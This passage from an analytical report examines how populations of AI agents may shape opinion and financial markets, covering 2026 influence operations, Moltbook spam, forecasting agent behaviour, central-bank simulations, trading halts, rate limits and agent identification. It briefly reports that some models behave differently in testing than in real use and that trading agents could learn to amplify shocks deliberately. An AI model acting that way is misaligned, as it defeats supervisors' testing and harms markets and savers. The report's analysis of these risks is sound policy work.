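A study they cite gives good reason to doubt that such campaigns persuade many people. Eady and colleagues (2023) examined the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. Schroeder and colleagues answer that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that people ran it, with limits on cost and speed that AI could remove. Cheaper and better-targeted posts could make a difference if the campaign had little effect because it reached too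 few people, but even far more posts might not if the people it reached had already made up their minds.

A field experiment on Reddit also suggests that crude methods have limited effects. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be humans or bots, for instance for a logical argument or as a lottery prize. They conclude that users may be resilient to simple manipulation, though not necessarily to schemes that simulate conversation. Giving an award is very different from political persuasion, so this is weak evidence about swarms.

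### Influence operations in 2026

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, officials and researchers described operations more modest than a swarm. In October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that all three countries were using AI tools to plan propaganda campaigns. Russia was the most aggressive around the midterms, but it wasn't clear whether anyone was yet using the new AI tactics to target the midterms.

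Public knowledge of such campaigns depends on who is looking for them. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, which can't cover undetected operations. Detection may also have become harder because cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners is weakening, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

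The clearest case is a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The risk here came from monoculture, with many people asking the same few chatbots, rather than from a crowd of personas. A falsehood that one chatbot repeats can reach all its users, without any network of suspicious accounts for a platform to find. None of these reports measures an effect on votes.

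### Which mechanisms need large numbers

Manufactured consensus needs many accounts because it works by making people see a large share of others doing something. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* gives an idea of how many it takes when the audience is agents rather than people. Each of 1,000 agents learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and then decided whether to share it too. The researchers made some randomly chosen agents share the post at the start and recorded how far it spread.

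In networks with a few very well-connected members, a post reached at least half of the agents only if enough of them shared it at the start. The threshold ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent of agents, depending on the post, and just below it the post spread much less. If the same percentages held on a platform with a million agents, an operator would need between 56,000 and 147,000 accounts. Choosing well-connected accounts would lower that number, and a better message might too. In a sparse network, a post in favour of gun rights reached 73 per cent of agents when only 1.6 per cent shared it at the start, because one sharing contact out of three was usually enough to persuade an agent. The other three posts never spread in this way.

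Tests of single agents predicted these thresholds well, but only when the tests covered every number of contacts that occurred in the network. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The full set of tests took about two million queries per post, for one small model with no memory.

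Manipulating a ranked feed takes far fewer accounts if they act early. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. They picked new posts with few votes and commented after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other accounts. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, so Li suspects that one operator ran them all.

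### Changes in opinion and in its measurement

Comment counts would have been a misleading measure of what Moltbook's agents cared about, because those four accounts wrote a third of the comments. Over the longer period that De Marzo and colleagues studied, spam flooded only 0.8 per cent of posts, but those posts held about half of all stored comments. The researchers could remove these posts because the spam was repetitive or came from few accounts. More varied personas would be harder to remove, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that detectors may also mistake real people for bots.

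Posts can misrepresent opinion even if every agent is honest and acts for a real person. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents support a new cycle lane and 400 oppose it. Everyone posts about it once a day, except 50 opponents whose agents each post 20 times. The forum then gets 600 posts in favour and 1,350 against each day, so 69 per cent of posts oppose a plan that 60 per cent of residents support. Counting people instead of posts would require an identity check, as it would for official comments.

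There is less evidence that agents make opinion itself harder to predict. The repeated music experiment shows that chance events early on can determine what a population of agents recommends, and that most models are more prone to this than people. But those agents were choosing songs, and nobody has run a political discussion on a live platform several times from the same starting point.

The evidence that agents make opinion more uniform is also weak. On Moltbook, the average subject of the posts settled within days, but individual posts stayed as varied as before, and agents didn't converge. None of these studies shows that agents on a live platform have changed what large numbers of people believe.

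The best-supported effect is therefore on the measurement of public opinion. It affects campaigns and newsrooms that judge the public mood from online posts, votes and trending topics, while pollsters who interview a random sample of people largely avoid it.

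## Simulating, measuring and limiting collective behaviour

A live forum discussion happens only once, but researchers could in principle copy the agents, which are software, and rerun it a thousand times. Regulators of human markets have never been able to rerun them this way. This ability matters for the premise that existing institutions don't offset the difficulty of prediction. An institution can offset that difficulty by forecasting what agents will do together, or by limiting the damage when forecasts fail.

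### From tests of one agent to a forecast

A forecast of an agent population takes four steps.

1. Test single agents in many situations, including those that other agents could create.
2. Summarise the answers in a response rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.
3. Simulate the population by letting many copies of the rule react to one another.
4. Compare the simulation with what real agents do, and correct the rule.

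Suppose savings agents can see what share x of a bank's deposits has already left, and tests suggest that a share F(x) = a + bx of the agents will then leave. The share that leaves on a rumour alone is a, and b measures how strongly agents respond to one another. Withdrawals stop when F(x) = x, at x = a/(1 − b). If a is 2 per cent, a fifth of the money leaves when b is 0.90, and two-fifths when b is 0.95.

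Telling those two values of b apart takes many tests. Once half the deposits have gone, 47 per cent of agents leave in the first case and 49.5 per cent in the second. If a tester puts an agent in that situation 400 times, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two cases. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 10,000 tests. Forecasting collective behaviour from tests of individual agents can therefore fail at the first step, if the tests leave out situations that agents create for each other, or at the second, because the simulation magnifies small errors in the rule.

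The third step estimates the spread across runs well, but the fourth can't check that estimate directly because the real system runs only once. The nearest substitute is to check many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives ranges meant to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time, about 90 of 100 outcomes should fall inside them. Daily prices provide 100 outcomes in a few months, while elections held every four years would take about 400 years to provide as many.

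The forecast horizon shrinks at the third step because the simulation has to start from the real system's current state, including every agent's memory, and nobody knows that state exactly. Weather forecasters handle this by restarting their models with fresh measurements, and a market simulator could do the same. Tail events are a problem from the first step onwards because ordinary tests contain few crises. Starting simulation runs in the middle of a crisis shows what the agents would do, but not how often crises will occur.

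Central banks already use agent-based models, which simulate each participant separately. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* calls them effective complementary tools that could be improved. One weakness is calibration, the process of adjusting a model's settings until its output resembles real data. *TraderTalk* (2024) reports no consensus on how to do this. A good match can also be uninformative. In Kohli's simulated market, ordinary volatility was almost the same with and without agents, so a model could reproduce it perfectly and still be wrong about forced selling.

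Language models make the second step harder because, as Lopez-Lira points out in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, they trade without the clear rules or objective function of a classic trading algorithm. Testers can't read a model's response rule from its code, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

Researchers have so far made comparisons with real deployments after the event. For example, De Marzo and colleagues found that copying explains most of what agents built on a public wiki. There seems to be no published case in which someone recorded a forecast in advance of how agents acting for many principals would behave together, and then checked it.

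### The advantage of copies, and how long it lasts

Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 people to run their music market in 16 worlds. With copied agents, an operator could run thousands of worlds with the same participants arriving in the same order. It could also change one thing at a time, such as a limit on trading. If the outcome has variance σ² across runs, the difference between two unrelated runs has variance 2σ². If both runs have the same agents, news and random numbers, their outcomes have a correlation r, and the variance of the difference is

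2σ²(1 − r).

When r is 0.95, the operator needs a twentieth as many runs to measure the limit's effect with the same precision. Nobody can do this with people, because they remember the first run.

However, the results go out of date. Suppose the agents in a market use models from five providers, and each provider updates its model every two months. On average, some of the agents would then change every 12 days. If a regulator took a month to test the agents, the population would change two or three times before the test was finished. Owners also rewrite prompts, and new users arrive with different goals.

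Copying an agent requires its model as well as its private instructions and memory, which its principal may refuse to share. Markets, forums and elections also still include people, who cannot be copied.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that some models behave differently in testing than in real use (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). If agents react less to a simulated crisis than they would to a real one because they detect the simulation, running it more times will make the forecast more precise without correcting the error.

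### What central banks are trying

The most relevant official project, Project Logos, is still under way. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare them under controlled conditions with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time. According to a project poster, they also want to find out what makes the agents' decisions correlated, how the agents amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

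BIS plans to publish a report and a proof of concept but has not released any findings. The fixed-rule managers provide a useful baseline that many studies of agents lack. But the published plans don't mention varying the number of agents, so the project may reveal more about the effects of similarity among agents than about the effects of their number.

The Bank of England also runs stress simulations in several rounds, in which financial firms learn of each other's actions and respond. Suppose 20 funds each plan to raise £1 billion in a crisis by selling bonds to the same dealers, who together will buy only £8 billion. Each plan looks sound on its own, but in the second round the funds learn that dealers will not buy £12 billion of the bonds. Some decide to sell shares instead, which changes the crisis for shareholders. Asking the funds only once would miss these interactions, just as testing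 each of the ten savers separately would.

Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests specifically for market shocks caused by AI, and accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), but agreed that such tests are valuable. The letter describes scenario analysis of AI's possible effects on the economy and markets, and simulation work on the conditions under which trading agents might herd.

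In the later speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system. Unlike Logos, which uses an invented market, the twin would model the real one, using each participant's actual holdings and debts. Supervisors would keep it up to date and could use it to simulate what would happen if the three largest bond funds all had to sell today.

The twin is only an idea so far, and it would need data that supervisors lack, including the agents' instructions and their total trades across platforms. Even a rough version could help find weak points, such as a dealer that too many funds rely on, because finding them doesn't require predicting when a crash will happen. But if supervisors published its warnings, agents would react to them, and the twin would have to model those reactions too.

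Central banks can use agents themselves. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents instructions, model specifications and reference material that let an ordinary coding agent do economic analysis for central bankers. Faster analysis narrows the gap between institutions and markets a little, although this tool runs conventional economic models and doesn't simulate populations of agents.

Institutions also have some time to prepare. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports on a survey of financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's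 Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

Much of the official guidance deals with one firm at a time. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has issued 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management. Many firms could follow all 12 and still sell on the same day. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, does recognise this wider problem, however, noting that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

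### Trading halts and rate limits

A fuse protects a house even if nobody can forecast which appliance will fail, and some limits on agents could work in the same way. The most familiar is a trading halt. If each fall of 1 per cent sets off enough forced selling for a further 0.9 per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 10 per cent. A halt after the fifth round of selling would stop it at

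1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.1 per cent.

The pause may only delay the rest of the selling, though. If nothing changes during the pause, the price falls the remaining 5.9 percentage points when trading resumes. If the pause brings in enough buyers to cut the feedback from 0.9 to 0.45, the total fall is about 4.6 per cent.

The recovery of futures prices after the pause on 6 May 2010 fits this account, but it is one case, and the pause did not cover individual shares. Halts also prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so, and they leave everyone without a current price.

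Agents could make a trading halt less useful. If most potential buyers are agents running on the same model, and they read the same news during the pause, they may come back with the same orders. The pause would then have to be long enough for people, or different kinds of agents, to decide to buy. Breeden mentioned market-wide "circuit breakers or kill switches" for faulty AI models only as something simulations could explore.

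Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time, so they suit problems where speed causes the harm. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Suppose a bank can pay out 10 per cent of its deposits at once and needs a day to borrow more. If agents withdraw 3 per cent an hour, the bank runs out of cash in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a rate limit held withdrawals to 0.4 per cent an hour, the cash would last 25 hours.

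For a customer with £5,000 in the bank, however, that cap would allow no more than £20 an hour, which might not cover the shopping. A cap that applies only during a surge would restrict customers much less. Kohli's cap on trading worked this way and was rarely needed when combined with other measures, though this evidence comes from one simulated stock market rather than a bank.

### Identifying agents

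A limit of ten orders per minute for each agent achieves little if the principal can start a hundred agents. Enforcing a limit for each principal requires knowing which principal each agent acts for. According to Business Quarter, a financial institution will need to establish which system started an automated transaction, which customer or organisation that system represented, and what authority it had.

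One way to prove this is a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that the recipient can check without trusting the agent. A bank might use one to confirm that an agent may spend up to £500 a month for a customer, without naming the customer. With such credentials, a forum could count people instead of posts. If the credentials also named the underlying model, a supervisor could estimate how many agents would react similarly to the same news.

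There is little direct evidence on how well this would work for agents, and the obstacles are partly commercial. Breeden warned of "walled gardens", because AI firms and payment systems are each developing their own ways for agents to deal with merchants. Identity checks can also expose private activity or exclude people without the right documents. Showing everyone the model's name would be unwise too. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, people gained at the agents' expense once they learned to predict them, and a trader who knew a rival's model could test a copy of it.

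Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This keeps out agents the institutions can't identify, but it also prevents customers from benefiting from good ones. Liability and compensation are also unsettled, so a principal may not know who pays when an authorised agent makes a bad transaction.

### Varying models and timings

Using different models, settings and schedules can make agents act less alike. In Kohli's simulations, variety in risk rules reduced forced selling far more than variety in model providers, so the priority is to vary whatever makes agents act at the same moment.

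Timing is the easiest to vary. If 10,000 agents all want to sell and each waits for a random time of up to an hour, about 167 sell per minute. The total is the same, but buyers have an hour to notice. But each agent would get a better price by selling first, so the people they act for have a reason to switch the delay off. An exchange can remove that advantage by collecting the orders that arrive within, say, a minute and carrying them out together at one price. Everybody then trades a little later, and prices reflect news more slowly.

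Variety among models has a different drawback, because someone has to use a model other than the best one. Regulators could instead accept that many firms depend on the same provider and supervise that provider directly. The UK has rules for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system, and the Treasury Committee wanted the government to apply them to the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden wrote to the committee in April, the government had not yet designated any suppliers under them.

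Breeden also suggested that agents' objectives could include public policy goals, such as not making a crash worse. Such a goal could conflict with a principal's interest in selling quickly. It could also make agents more alike if they all received the same wording, as the drivers' agents did in the road experiment.

### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious limit in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They call a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and define its permeability as how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. They expect a large, highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

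Giving agents their own currency is one way to make the boundary between their market and the ordinary economy less permeable. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for agent currency, which it can spend on a request its owner cares about more. Limiting the exchange of this currency for ordinary money would slow the spread of a crisis. If agents hold currency worth £10 billion and can convert 2 per cent of the total per day, they can convert at most £200 million on the first day of a panic in the agent market.

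The limit slows conversion but does not prevent losses. If the credits lose 80 per cent of their value, their owners are £8 billion poorer even if they never convert any, and a lender who accepted credits as security may get into financial trouble immediately. Separation could also make the agent market more volatile, because ordinary buyers would find it harder to step in during a crash. Tomašev and colleagues accept that isolation can only be partial, because an agent economy that nobody could enter or leave would be useless.

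They offer no experiment that tests separation. Their main evidence that it is needed is high-frequency trading and the 2010 crash, which show that fast markets can fail but not that a separate currency would have contained the failure. They also point out that no single actor controls permeability. Customers who want fewer restrictions can leave a platform that isolates its agents for one that doesn't. Sealed markets may be more practical for testing new agents in high-risk sectors before they deal with the public.

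Brunnermeier recommends a related arrangement for finance, in which markets are segmented so that people could still trade if an agent market had to close. But maintaining the human segment would mean paying for staff and systems that are slower than agents, even when the agent market is running normally, and the operator would need to identify agents to keep them out.

### When agents react to the limit

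A limit that everyone knows about can cause the behaviour it is meant to contain. Suppose a share has fallen from 100 to 95, and trading stops if it reaches 93. An agent sees a 60 per cent chance that the price will recover to 98 and a 40 per cent chance that it will fall further. Without a halt, the agent could still sell at about 92 if the price kept falling. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 92 = 95.6, so it waits rather than selling at 95. With a halt, it might be unable to sell until trading resumes at 88. That reduces the value of waiting to 94, so the agent sells now. If thousands of agents make the same calculation, their sales trigger the halt.

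Economists call this the magnet effect. It may have contributed to the fall in Chinese shares in January 2016, when the stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on the first trading day of the year and again three days later. The second time, it fell from the first limit to the second within a few minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the system that night. Shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that the halts caused the rush, but two limits so close together gave investors an obvious reason to sell before trading stopped.

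Agents could respond to such rules faster and more uniformly than people, and some might deliberately exploit them. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). An agent that profits from falling prices could learn to push a share towards its limit so that others sell early and drive the price down further.

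A secret or random threshold would be harder to exploit, but honest investors could not plan for it. It would also conflict with Brunnermeier's advice that central banks adopt simpler rules and less strategic ambiguity to prepare for AI agents. Gradual limits avoid some of these problems. If an exchange slowed trading a little with each further 1 per cent fall, an agent would gain less by selling just before any particular point. Agents would still have some reason to sell early, and traders with urgent needs would face delays more often than under a halt used only in a severe crash.

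Simulations could compare sudden and gradual limits using the same agents and news. The agents would have to know the rules and play repeatedly, because a limit that works the first time may fail once they learn to anticipate it.
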